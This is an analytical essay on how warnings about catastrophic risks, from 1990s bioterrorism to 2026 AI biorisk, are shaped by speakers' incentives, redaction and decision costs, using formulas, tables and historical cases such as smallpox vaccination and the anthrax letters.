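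In biology, researchers can often let others check a warning while keeping secret the method an attacker would want. Legislators need to know who could use the method, how likely those people are to succeed and under what conditions it was tested, and researchers can safely publish most of that. This is harder in cryptography, because just naming the system that has a weakness tells attackers where to look.

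Sharing a method with only a few people is also difficult. In December 2011 a US advisory board asked two research teams to publish their conclusions about bird flu without the methods. Officials could not find a workable way to give the methods only to people who needed them, and in March 2012 the board approved revised versions of both papers, one by a split vote.

### Briefings, reviewers and summaries

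Anthropic redacted METR's report to keep information from competitors, but it also withheld the full version from a parliamentary committee, even though the committee does not compete with it. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business and science committee, asked for the full report on 27 November. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, replied on 4 December that the material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers (White 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). White accepted that the refusal "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

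Byrne replied the same day. His letter, also titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but not for withholding it from a committee that would read it in private. He added that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. Byrne has the better argument on confidential disclosure, unless Anthropic believes that the committee would leak the material. In the United States, Mowshowitz endorsed a proposal that Congress subpoena the company.

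In a *closed briefing*, legislators can question the people who hold the evidence, but they usually can't show it to their own expert or quote it in a debate. Many also don't read the documents they are entitled to see. Before the 2002 vote on war with Iraq, senators could read a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons that was about 90 pages long, but *The Washington Post* later reported that no more than six had read beyond its five-page summary.

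A *cleared reviewer*, an outside expert allowed to see private material, has the time and skill that most legislators lack. METR noticed the difference between "less than two" and 1.97. In May it had also judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence, given its small sample and its framing (METR, 2026). But reviewers depend on the company for access. Partway through the autumn assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making its models more capable. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR took no payment, but one of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

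A *published summary* is available to everyone and lets legislators argue in the open, but its author decides which doubts to leave out. When US intelligence agencies produced a public version of their 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs, they removed many of the qualifiers and obscured the dissents. Hiding those doubts made a mistaken warning seem stronger, so withholding evidence does not always weaken a warning.

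For most AI claims, the best arrangement is probably a public summary written by the reviewer instead of the company, with a list of what the reviewer saw but could not describe. METR published such a list. Readers still can't check the conclusion, but they know which parts they have to take on trust. A committee can then use a closed briefing to ask about those parts, instead of spending it learning what the report was about.

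### Counting warnings that never arrived

Lost warnings are harder to study than exaggerated ones, which can be found in newspapers and hearing transcripts. The lost warnings that do come to light are an unusual sample. Suppose officials set aside 200 warnings and four come true. After each disaster, investigators find the memo that predicted it. Nobody looks for the other 196, so the public concludes that officials ignore correct warnings, when 98 percent of the warnings they set aside were wrong. Roberta Wohlstetter described a version of this problem in her 1962 book on Pearl Harbor. The relevant signals were easy to pick out after the attack, but beforehand they had been mixed in with many others that pointed elsewhere.

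Researchers find too few lost warnings, but this bias works in the opposite direction, because the warnings they do find are correct more often than lost warnings in general. A fairer count would start from a list made before anyone knew the outcome and follow every item on it. The government's index of 30 withheld records is one such list, and METR's statements about redaction are another. Neither would include a review that a company had vetoed in full.

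The 2026 cases are also limited to those in which somebody complained, sued or eventually disclosed what had happened, so they show that each kind of attenuation occurs but not how often. The scale of the Soviet programme stayed hidden until a defector revealed it, 17 years after Moscow signed the treaty.

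## Who gains when a claim is made louder or quieter?

Officials in the 1990s could expect blame for ignoring a warning that came true, and little thanks for the money saved by ignoring one that didn't. People who give or dismiss warnings also face rewards and penalties. Simple arithmetic shows how far these incentives can move the risk they state from the risk they believe.

### The price of each mistake

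Suppose a speaker privately gives an attack the probability *p* but publicly states the probability *r*. If the attack happens, critics punish the speaker for stating too little. If it doesn't, they punish the speaker for stating too much. As with the Brier score, let the penalty grow with the square of the error, but give the two mistakes different weights: *M* for a missed disaster and *F* for a false alarm. The speaker's expected penalty is

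*M × p × (1 − r)² + F × (1 − p) × r²*

and the statement that makes it smallest is

*r = Mp ÷ (Mp + F(1 − p))*

If the two weights are equal, the speaker does best by stating exactly what he or she believes. If a speaker believes the risk is 10 percent and a missed disaster would be nine times as bad for him or her as a false alarm, the formula gives 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.9), and the speaker states 50 percent. With the weights reversed, the same person states 1.2 percent. A company may have these reversed weights if it fears losing customers or having its statements used against it in a lawsuit. Two witnesses with identical beliefs could therefore give a committee figures that differ by a factor of about forty.

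If nobody can ever show that a warning was wrong, *F* is zero, and anyone who thinks the attack possible at all does best by stating a probability of 100 percent. People who say "not if but when" without giving a date are making this kind of warning.

A listener who knew the weights could work backwards to the speaker's real belief, but legislators have to guess them. If they assume that every witness exaggerates as much as the one in the example, they will interpret an honest estimate of 10 percent as 1.2 percent, which gives honest witnesses a reason to exaggerate.

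The formula leaves out conscience, and it assumes that speakers adjust their words, which they often don't need to do. Even if all the experts Richard Clarke brought to President Clinton in April 1998 were sincere, Clinton would still have heard one side because of how Clarke chose them.

### The advisers of 1998

The record of the 1990s doesn't fit very well with the obvious explanation that agencies exaggerated the threat to get bigger budgets. In March 1998, Clarke used an exercise to frighten department leaders, who would not have needed it if their departments had been inflating the threat to get money.

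Other people did ask for money. The American Society for Microbiology, which represented some 42,000 scientists, sent Michael Osterholm to the Senate in June 1998 to request more for public health and basic research. At the request of Frank Young's office, an Institute of Medicine committee recommended a research programme. Wright found that it was mostly about weapons agents, not the diseases that usually make Americans ill. Clarke also gained, because a presidential directive that May made him national coordinator for counterterrorism and gave him a seat at Cabinet-level discussions of the subject, though not a large staff or budget.

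The best-documented commercial interest belonged to Thomas Monath, who had run virology at the Army's biodefence institute and was by then a vice president of OraVax, a small vaccine company in Massachusetts. At the meeting he argued that the government lacked the vaccines it needed. Wright describes OraVax as in serious financial trouble and trying to win a Pentagon subcontract for smallpox vaccine. But in OraVax's *Form 10-K Annual Report* (1998), filed ten days before the meeting, managers told investors that a Pentagon programme had already selected the company to make vaccines against smallpox and other diseases, so Monath probably did not stand to gain the military work from the meeting. The managers also described the civilian market for these vaccines as "limited", however, and the experts later recommended a $420 million civilian stockpile of vaccines and antibiotics. Outside investors'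 shares in OraVax were then worth about $18 million.

The company eventually did well from smallpox vaccine. In September 2000 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention gave it a contract for 40 million doses, according to Democracy Now!'s *Bio-Terrorism–a Phantom Menace?* (2000). By then OraVax belonged to a British firm, which took the name Acambis. Acambis won a second contract, for 155 million doses, in November 2001, according to California Healthline's *HHS Awards $428M Smallpox Vaccine Contract to Acambis*. BioWorld names Monath as its chief scientific officer in 2003. The September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters came before the second contract and are enough to explain it. None of this is evidence that Monath said anything he didn't believe. Donald Henderson, who had no vaccine to sell, had said the month before the meeting that the country needed at least 20 million more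 doses.

Most of the other experts also had something to gain, then or later. Craig Venter pressed for federal support for gene sequencing, his speciality, and founded the sequencing company Celera a month afterwards. Joshua Lederberg and Young joined the scientific board of EluSys, a biodefence company that started in May 1998 and won an Army contract in 2000. According to Wright, everyone in the group except Barbara Rosenberg eventually benefited through companies with biodefence contracts.

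To show that an interest changed what someone said, a researcher would have to compare the person's public statements with what they said before the interest arose, with what they said in private, or with the views of equally expert people without that interest. Lederberg was giving the same warning in 1990, eight years before EluSys existed, so his later seat on its board can't have produced the belief, though it might have made it harder to give up. For Monath, the public record contains no earlier statement to compare.

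Ken Alibek's case is more mixed. The former Soviet weapons scientist became president of a biodefence company. His *Biological Weapons in the 21st Century* lists that position above his old Soviet one and warns that the threat is real "as never before". In 2007 David Willman of the *Los Angeles Times* reported that Alibek had won about $28 million in federal grants and contracts for himself or for organisations that employed him. His description of the Soviet programme holds up, because he gave it to the CIA in secret years before he had a company, and Vladimir Pasechnik had already described much of the same work. His views on what terrorists might do deserve more caution, because he had no special experience of terrorists and fear of them created demand for his services.

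Sceptics had interests as well. The General Accounting Office exists to find waste. Paul Pillar complained that preparations for chemical and biological attacks took money from other counterterrorism work, the kind his own centre did, although he published the complaint after leaving the centre.

### Who speaks about AI, and what they want

| Speaker | Reasons to raise the alarm | Reasons to lower it |
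|---|---|---|
| AI developers | A dangerous product sounds like a powerful one; rules may burden rivals more | Lawsuits, lost sales, restrictions on their own models |
| Open-model companies and their investors | Few, unless the danger comes from a rival | Rules could stop them from releasing models that anyone can download |
| Safety groups and their funders | Donations and influence depend on concern | Loss of credibility with specialists and of access to companies |
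| Security agencies | Blame for a missed attack; larger budgets | Secrecy; a wish to use the same tools themselves |
| News organisations | Alarming headlines attract readers | Readers tire of a danger that never arrives |
| Sceptical academics | Grants for studying the risk | A reputation for debunking; in most years nothing happens |
| Candidates | Worried voters; donors who want regulation | Donors who oppose it |

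Developers face the strongest pressures both to amplify claims of catastrophe and to play them down. Their public assessments of biological risk have become more serious. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an overview from early 2026, notes that a year earlier no company had put a model in its high-risk category for biology. By December 2025 OpenAI was describing GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. Test scores rose over the same period, and a company that puts its model in a higher risk category commits itself to more expensive safeguards, so the warnings may not be just marketing. The pressure may affect the quality of the tests more than the public assessments. Transformer doubts that companies racing one another will run laboratory trials carefully enough to learn much from them.

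Legal risk makes a company's statements harder to interpret. Someone who is harmed can quote its warnings in court as proof that it knew of the danger, but a company that knew and kept quiet is usually in a worse position. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. Under US securities law, a company can be liable for leaving an important risk out of its prospectus, so lawyers list every danger they can think of. A legislator should therefore give a warning in a prospectus less weight than the same warning volunteered in a speech. Enthusiasm about what the models can do, by contrast, helps the share price.

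The Federal Trade Commission has made it riskier for AI companies to reassure the public. In *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026), CBS News reported that the commission was looking into possible violations of consumer protection law and had reportedly asked for documents on incidents and safeguards. The commission polices deceptive claims, so a company that exaggerated the safety of its product would have reason to worry. As an unwelcome side effect, employees could become reluctant to put their doubts in writing.

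Investors in AI make money if adoption is fast and rules are light. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, said of the September 2026 alarm, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He also suggested that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Unlike most claims about motive, this one can be investigated, because arranging a resignation should leave evidence such as messages or meetings.

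Abi Olvera, who interviewed biosecurity practitioners for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, makes a similar point about campaigners in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*. She argues that the people who understand the risk best mostly work in laboratories and government and seldom write about it publicly. Advocacy groups fill the gap, and their incentives push them toward worst cases. This is her judgement from the interviews, and she has not measured it. The practitioners also disagreed about how many people in American academia have the skill and access to misuse a virus's genome. One estimated 6,000 to 10,000 and another 40 to 70, so a legislator who consulted practitioners instead of campaigners would still not get one reliable number.

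The funders' influence reaches into Congress. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon of *Politico* reported that a network backed by Open Philanthropy, a large donor to AI safety and biosecurity work, was paying for AI specialists in congressional offices. An aide who writes the memo on a hearing is a powerful amplification station, so it is fair to ask who pays the aide. But the donor had supported biosecurity for years before chatbots existed, and it presumably chose people who already shared its concerns. As with the 1998 panel, the selection could produce the bias even if everyone says only what they believe.

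Both sides of the debate over AI regulation fund candidates. A campaign fund called Leading the Future began in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Its donors included investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who want stronger rules.

### The charge of regulatory capture

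*Regulatory capture* means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it should be controlling. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because rules can keep competitors out. In AI, the charge is that large developers frighten legislators into requiring licences and tests that only large developers can afford. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1 percent of revenue from a company that earns $20 billion, but 40 percent from one that earns $50 million. A developer that gives its model away may have no revenue to cover the cost.

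In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying". Two years later, Sacks accused Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy "based on fear-mongering". In October 2026 Hallas reported in *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls* that critics warned the safety push was meant to sideline American companies that favour open models. Meta was releasing open models when LeCun spoke, so he had a stake in the argument too.

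Some people who want regulation also make the charge. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump a fool for saying AI needed no regulation, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. This position is more consistent than using the charge to justify doing nothing, which would also benefit some companies.

Defenders of the developers have several replies. Some of the rules the developers support spare small companies. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, which Anthropic endorsed, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Some of the concern is older than the companies. Dario Amodei co-wrote a well-known paper on AI safety in 2016, five years before he helped found Anthropic, though the paper was about accidents, not weapons. And the developers don't lobby as a cartel, since OpenAI's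 president and Anthropic have paid for opposing campaigns.

These replies weaken the charge but do not refute it, because a company can believe its warnings and still prefer the version of a rule that hurts its rivals most. The better test is to check who has to pay under a bill, who is exempt and who writes the technical standards. By that test, the charge is strongest against licensing schemes, such as the one Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed in 2023, because a licence has high fixed costs and somebody has to decide who deserves one. The charge is weak against DNA screening, which would give AI developers no obvious advantage over one another.

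DNA companies that already voluntarily screen their orders bear a cost that some competitors avoid. A legal requirement would remove that disadvantage, so their executives' support for mandatory screening is less selfless than it looks, although the rule might still be a good one.

### The lawsuit over a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling on the industry to co-operate to slow AI development and strengthen safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued in a federal court in California, as reported in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They allege that the four companies made an illegal agreement and that slower progress would make paid subscriptions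 less valuable. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own and that all the companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They object to a joint decision, a "shortcut" that replaces "individual accountability" with collective restraint, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They trace it to a July statement in which senior staff at several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone. The staff meant this pressure as a reason for government action, but the plaintiffs cite the statement as an early sign of collusion.

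Companies do not break US antitrust law merely by behaving alike, so the plaintiffs will need evidence of an agreement. An essay and three public replies are weak evidence of one. Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to cover safety discussions, which suggests he knew such discussions carried legal risk. Altman's reply is more useful to the plaintiffs, because he wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law "to begin the work".

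After this suit, an executive who says that AI is dangerous and that everyone should slow down risks being sued for it. That risk makes the statement somewhat more credible, but not much, because a joint slowdown could also be profitable. The leading companies would spend less on computing and stay ahead. What the companies do next would be better evidence of whether they are motivated by concern or profit, for instance whether one of them slows down while its rivals carry on.

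The people bringing the case also have interests, and they make alarming claims too. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety. The dispute began with fears that AI would escape human control, but legislators who hear about it will probably not distinguish those fears from fears about weapons. Trump had already rejected the calls for regulation, and Fortune reports that he described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy".

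### Does it help that the warning comes from industry?

Peter Bergen, a journalist and terrorism specialist at the think tank New America, takes a kinder view of the executives. In 2026 he recalled that after 2001 officials exaggerated the danger of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, and that this fear helped lead the United States into the Iraq War. He thinks the present alarm about AI is more credible because it comes from the industry's leaders rather than politicians.

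He is right that one motive is missing. The president has dismissed the alarm, so the administration can hardly be using it to justify a war. Industry leaders also see test results that outsiders don't. But in the 1990s, Lederberg, Patrick and other technical experts were also warning about bioterrorism before presidents and senators repeated the warning, and their expertise did not keep the claims accurate.

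Bergen's main example, the open letter of June 2026 that Altman and Hassabis signed, is a poor test of the executives' honesty because they had very little to lose by signing. The letter was about exam questions, described the evidence as mixed, and supported duties that would fall on other companies.

Executives are also better informed about their models than about the people who might misuse them. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that there might be a large number of "malicious (but otherwise average) people", and that one of them would sooner or later use an easy way to kill millions if they had one. That claim is about intent. At about the same time, his company admitted, in a passage that Transformer quotes, to having "a limited understanding of the threat actors", partly because security agencies restrict the information. An executive's word should count for more on what a model can do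 than on who would want to attack.

Bergen also cites stronger evidence than the identity of the speakers. Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian militant group, who described using AI to plan attacks and design explosives. None of this involved biological or other mass-casualty weapons, but it does show real terrorists adopting AI for operations, regardless of who reports it.

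### Statements against interest

American courts normally exclude second-hand statements, but they make an exception when the original speaker is unavailable and the statement was so damaging to that person's finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if it were true. By the same reasoning, a listener should give a warning less weight if the speaker would probably have given it even if there were no danger.

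Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a danger is serious. A speaker who profits from alarm might warn of it 90 percent of the time if it is serious and 60 percent of the time if it isn't. The warning should then raise the legislator's estimate only to about 14 percent. If the speaker loses by giving the warning, and would still give it 90 percent of the time if the danger is serious but only 10 percent of the time if it isn't, the estimate should rise to 50 percent.

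Few statements about AI and weapons clearly meet this standard. Anthropic's admission that its chemical and biological classifiers had an eleven-month gap comes close, since it embarrassed the company and harmed no rival. Sayash Kapoor's signature on the open letter also comes close, because he is a sceptic. Two other examples played down the risk. Active Site published a trial in which AI did not help more beginners finish, although an organisation that studies biological risk would attract more attention with a frightening result, and Robert Kupperman admitted overstatement in 1995. A developer would meet the standard by supporting a rule that burdened it more than its competitors, and an investor in open models would meet it by publishing evidence that one of them was too dangerous to release.

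Coxon's resignation is harder to classify. He gave up his job, but people who leave AI companies with a warning also gain an audience.

Someone who stands to gain from a claim can still be right. Monath's company had smallpox vaccine to sell, and the government did have too little of it, which officials could confirm by counting the doses. When legislators can check a claim like that, they don't need to know who profits from it. But nobody can yet count the people who would use AI to carry out attacks, so a speaker's interest in such a claim is a good reason to ask someone with a different interest, though not a reason to assume the opposite is true.

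## What does it cost to overstate or understate the danger?

A distorted claim does practical harm only when it changes what somebody does. If a senator hears that a risk is ten times larger than it is, but votes as they would have anyway, the exaggeration does no harm in that vote. Whether a wrong figure changes a decision depends largely on how much the measure under debate would cost.

### A rule for deciding

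Let *p* be the chance of an attack in any one year and *L* the loss it would cause, so that the expected loss is *p × L* a year. A measure that costs *C* a year and removes a share *r* of the expected loss saves *r × p × L* on average. It is worth taking when that saving is larger than *C*, which means when

*p > C ÷ (r × L)*

For illustration, suppose that an attack would cost $1 trillion and that each measure below would remove 10 percent of the expected loss.

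| Yearly cost of the measure | Worth taking if the yearly risk is above | If the risk is 0.1% | If the risk is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 0.05% | Take it | Take it |
| $500 million | 0.5% | Reject it | Take it |
| $20 billion | 20% | Reject it | Reject it |

If the true risk is 0.1 percent and a witness says 1 percent, only the middle decision changes. Legislators pay $500 million a year for a measure that saves $100 million a year on average, so the exaggeration wastes $400 million a year. If the true risk is 1 percent and a witness says 0.1 percent, they turn down the same measure, which would have saved $1 billion a year on average, so the understatement costs $500 million a year. The two mistakes are about equally expensive, but auditors can find the first in the budget, while nobody can detect the second until there is an attack.

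An inflated death toll has the same effect as an inflated probability, because multiplying *L* by ten divides every threshold by ten. Neither exaggeration should affect the choice between two defences against the same attack, since it inflates the benefits of both equally. Both do damage when legislators decide how much to spend in total, or how to divide money among different threats.

The rule has limits because nobody knows *L*, and the average loss can be far from the typical one. Suppose nine attacks in ten would cost $100 billion and the tenth would cost $10 trillion. The average is $1.09 trillion, so the $500 million measure is worth taking once the yearly risk reaches just under 0.5 percent. A legislator who pictured only the most likely attack would set that threshold at 5 percent. More than nine-tenths of the average comes from the worst case, which is rare and has the least evidence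 behind it.

Officials have reason to act below the threshold when the harm would be irreversible and they can later undo the measure. A government can cancel a vaccine contract, but nobody can recall a contagious virus or an AI model that users have already downloaded. The same reasoning counts against irreversible measures, such as wars. Measures can also cause harm that isn't financial, such as vaccine injuries and lost privacy, and the people harmed may not be the ones who benefit.

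Finally, a measure can increase the risk it is supposed to reduce. Critics of US biodefence think something like this happened there. If a measure added 0.01 percentage points to the yearly probability of a $1 trillion attack, it would cause $100 million of expected harm a year, twice the price of the cheapest measure in the table.

### The bill for biodefence

In a 2010 book chapter, Leitenberg estimated that $64 billion had been appropriated for biodefence since the anthrax letters, with another $7 billion a year proposed. (Elsewhere in the chapter he uses $57 billion.) He contrasted this spending with the five Americans killed by bioterrorism and the estimated 99,000 people who died each year of infections caught in hospital.

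The contrast doesn't refute the worry about a rare catastrophe, because people who hold it would also expect most years to pass without deaths. The rule is a better test, and by it, spending $7 billion a year to halve the loss from a $1 trillion attack is worthwhile if the yearly risk is above 1.4 percent. Luca Righetti estimates the present risk of an epidemic started by an individual or small group at 0.15 percent, about a ninth of that. At his figure, the loss would have to exceed $9 trillion to justify the spending. A loss that large is conceivable, since the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. But the spending would then make sense only if it worked against a pandemic, and much of it went on anthrax, which doesn't spread from person to person.

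In *Avoiding the Plague*, a report for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank, Sherman (2007) found that federal biodefence spending had risen about 330 percent in real terms since before September 2001, to $8 billion a year, and that the rapid growth had apparently caused a lot of waste. Yet he thought the government could usefully spend another $1–5 billion a year, mainly on drugs that work against many agents. Only $146 million of the $8 billion, less than 2 percent, went to non-military prevention such as laboratory security and arms control, where he expected small sums to achieve the most. So the government could have been spending too much on some defences and too little on others.

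Leitenberg also charged that biodefence took money from ordinary public health. Between 2000 and 2008, chronic disease funding at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stayed roughly flat while its bioterrorism funding grew enormously. That doesn't prove diversion, because Congress might not otherwise have given the extra money to heart disease or diabetes. The National Academies' *Review of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's Smallpox Vaccination Program* provides better evidence. It quotes an expert committee's alarm that officials had moved some of the new funds from general health infrastructure to preparations for single agents.

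His most serious charge is about safety. He estimates that before 2001 perhaps several hundred scientists worked with the pathogens and toxins that US law now restricts. By August 2008 the government had authorised 14,797 people at 399 institutions. Some of the increase may reflect better counting, since the main registration law dates from 2002. But if each person with access had a one-in-a-million chance of mounting an attack in a given year, the yearly risk would be 0.03 percent with 300 people and 1.5 percent with 14,797.

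The real rate of insider attacks per person is unknown, but the FBI's conclusion that an Army scientist sent the anthrax letters makes the threat hard to dismiss. In 2009, staff at his old laboratory finished an inventory and found 9,202 vials that were not recorded in its database. A Government Accountability Office official told Congress that year that growth in the number of researchers would "inevitably" increase the risk of an attack by an insider. Sherman wanted more biodefence money overall but thought the planned expansion of laboratories might be excessive and even dangerous.

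### What the money bought

Defenders of the spending can point to the response to the 2001 anthrax letters. In 1999, after the previous year's warnings, the CDC and its partners set up a network of laboratories able to identify dangerous agents. A member laboratory in Florida quickly identified anthrax in the first victim, and the network went on to test more than 100,000 samples. A national drug stockpile, also new in 1999, supplied antibiotics, which health officials advised some 10,000 people to take for 60 days. Most of those people had probably not inhaled a dangerous dose, so nobody can say how many lives the antibiotics saved. But without the warnings of the 1990s, the response would have been slower.

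The spending also helped in later epidemics, sometimes in ways nobody had planned. When mpox spread around the world in 2022, US health workers used a vaccine that the government had paid a company to develop against smallpox, a related disease. Smallpox vaccine was supposed to be the clearest example of a purchase with no everyday use. The laboratory network also already had a test. However, the government had let millions of earlier doses expire, and there was too little vaccine in the first months of the outbreak.

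When Covid-19 arrived, the US government's medical stockpile had too few masks. In 2021 *The New York Times* reported that for most of the previous decade the government had spent nearly half of the stockpile's annual budget of about half a billion dollars on one company's anthrax vaccines. A warning about infectious disease in general would have led to different purchases from a warning about anthrax.

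### Vaccinating against an extinct disease

In December 2002 President George W. Bush announced a campaign to vaccinate Americans against smallpox, which no longer existed outside laboratories. The first phase was for about 500,000 health workers, and the second for up to ten million emergency workers. Fewer than 40,000 civilians took part. In June 2003 the government's vaccine advisers recommended ending the vaccinations.

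Leitenberg blames "Dark Winter", a 2001 exercise that simulated a smallpox attack and alarmed Vice President Dick Cheney. The Heritage Foundation's *Public Health and National Security Planning* also argued publicly for offering everyone the vaccine on a voluntary basis, on the grounds that even a localised attack could kill a million or more people. The case for vaccination depended heavily on this vulnerability assessment. The old vaccine killed roughly one in every million first-time recipients. In an attack that killed a million Americans, the average person would have had about a 1 in 290 chance of dying, so a fully protective vaccine would have been worth its risk if the chance of such an attack was above 0.03 percent. If the attack would have killed only a thousand people, the threshold would have been 29 percent.

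Health workers face more exposure than the average person, which lowers these thresholds. But the vaccine also works when given within a few days of exposure, so workers could have waited for the first case. To choose, they needed to know how likely an attack was, but officials said only that there was no evidence of an imminent attack. According to the Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005), officials never fully explained the public health reasoning, and gave only vague reasons for departing from their advisers' recommendations. Congress did not enact a compensation plan for vaccine injuries until April 2003. Surveys that the Institute of Medicine reviewed showed workers weighing a known risk from the vaccine against an unknown benefit. Most declined, which was reasonable given how little they had been told about the threat.

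### The message from al-Qaeda

Warnings can also reach people who would use them to do harm. On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's deputy leader, wrote to its military chief, Muhammad Atef, about a book on biological and chemical weapons. He wrote that, despite the weapons' extreme danger, "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to ..." by repeatedly expressing concern that they were simple to make from easily available materials. According to *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, the two men started a weapons programme the following month with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000.

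Leitenberg concludes from al-Zawahiri's message that American alarm provoked the programme. The message is unusually direct evidence, since terrorists rarely record where they got an idea, but it is less conclusive than he suggests. Al-Zawahiri was recommending a project to a colleague and may have cited the enemy's fear to make it more appealing. Leitenberg himself also dates al-Qaeda's effort to obtain anthrax from 1997, two years before the message. Al-Zawahiri picked out the warnings' claim that the weapons were easy to make. Sceptics had been disputing that claim, and officials could have dropped it without weakening the case for vaccines or laboratories.

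How much harm the message did depends on how far the programme got, and accounts differ. Leitenberg calls the work "extremely incompetent". An account published by Harvard's Belfer Center describes a "sophisticated" project that al-Zawahiri ran personally and that aimed at mass casualties in the United States. The opening budget fits Leitenberg's description better. But after the invasion of Afghanistan, American intelligence agencies found that the programme was more advanced than they had thought. They had underestimated the one group seriously trying to make the weapons during the same years that officials were exaggerating how easy the weapons were to make.

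### The war in Iraq

The journalist Ron Suskind reported in 2006 that Cheney responded to intelligence about Pakistani scientists and al-Qaeda in November 2001 by proposing that the government treat a 1 percent chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda as a certainty. Replacing 1 percent with 100 percent in the decision rule makes a measure look worthwhile at up to a hundred times the spending that a 1 percent chance justifies.

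Bush and his officials told Congress and the public that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction and might give them to terrorists. US intelligence agencies wrongly believed the first claim, so officials mostly exaggerated how certain the agencies were about it. But Leitenberg notes that the agencies had always thought a state was extremely unlikely to help terrorists with biological weapons. Officials who presented the two claims together made the second seem as well founded as the first. Leitenberg's leading example of false information about biological weapons that led to a disastrous decision is the claim that Iraq had built mobile laboratories to make them.

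The invasion and the civil war that followed killed some 200,000 Iraqi civilians and more than 4,400 American service members. Fear of terrorist weapons was the main public argument for the war, and Bush probably would not have won the vote without it, but there were other causes. Congress had made the removal of Saddam Hussein official policy in 1998, and within days of 11 September 2001, before anyone had heard of the anthrax letters, some officials wanted to attack Iraq. The administration also badly underestimated *C*. Its budget director expected the war to cost $50 to $60 billion, but Congress eventually appropriated more than $800 billion.

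### Reassurance that came too soon

On 15 October 2001 an aide to Senator Tom Daschle opened a letter containing anthrax spores. Staff at the Capitol soon received antibiotics. The letter had passed through the Brentwood sorting office in Washington, but health officials thought a sealed envelope would protect the people handling it, and postal managers told the workers they were at little risk. Brentwood stayed open until 21 October. Thomas Morris, who worked there, died that day, and his coworker Joseph Curseen died the next.

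Canadian defence researchers had recently found that a sealed letter could leak, and had emailed their results to the CDC early that month, but nobody there read them in time. At the price the US government negotiated for antibiotics that week, 60 days of pills for about 2,000 workers would have cost around $230,000. Even if health officials thought the danger was small, they should have offered the pills because they couldn't be sure the building was uncontaminated. Closing every sorting office in the country would have been a much harder decision and, given what they knew, probably the wrong one.

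Delays to safeguards against AI misuse are less visible, because nobody is known to have died from them. The Trump administration's revised DNA screening policy was about 15 months late. If screening costs $50 million a year and saves an average of $100 million a year, as in the table at a risk of 0.1 percent, the delay cost about $60 million. That is small next to $64 billion, but the comparison is unfair to people who warn about understatement, because the cost of delay has to be estimated unless the disaster happens, while critics of overreaction can cite an actual cost.

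### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

Most of the research on this question is about weather. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes across the United States and found that they killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. A typical increase in the false-alarm rate (one standard deviation) went with 12 to 29 percent more deaths. The geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter had earlier found a much smaller effect in South Carolina. Most residents who evacuated for hurricanes that then missed them in 1996 said the false alarms would not stop them from leaving next time.

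Experiments suggest that false alarms do reduce people's willingness to follow warnings, but only modestly. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) had participants decide when to treat roads for ice in a simulated job. More false alarms made them somewhat less willing to follow advice, but telling them the probability of frost improved their trust and decisions more than reducing false alarms did. False reassurance also damages trust. Joseph Ripberger and colleagues (2015) found that people who thought their weather service had missed tornadoes or raised false alarms trusted it less. Researchers who interviewed Brentwood's postal workers after the anthrax attacks also heard a great deal of distrust.

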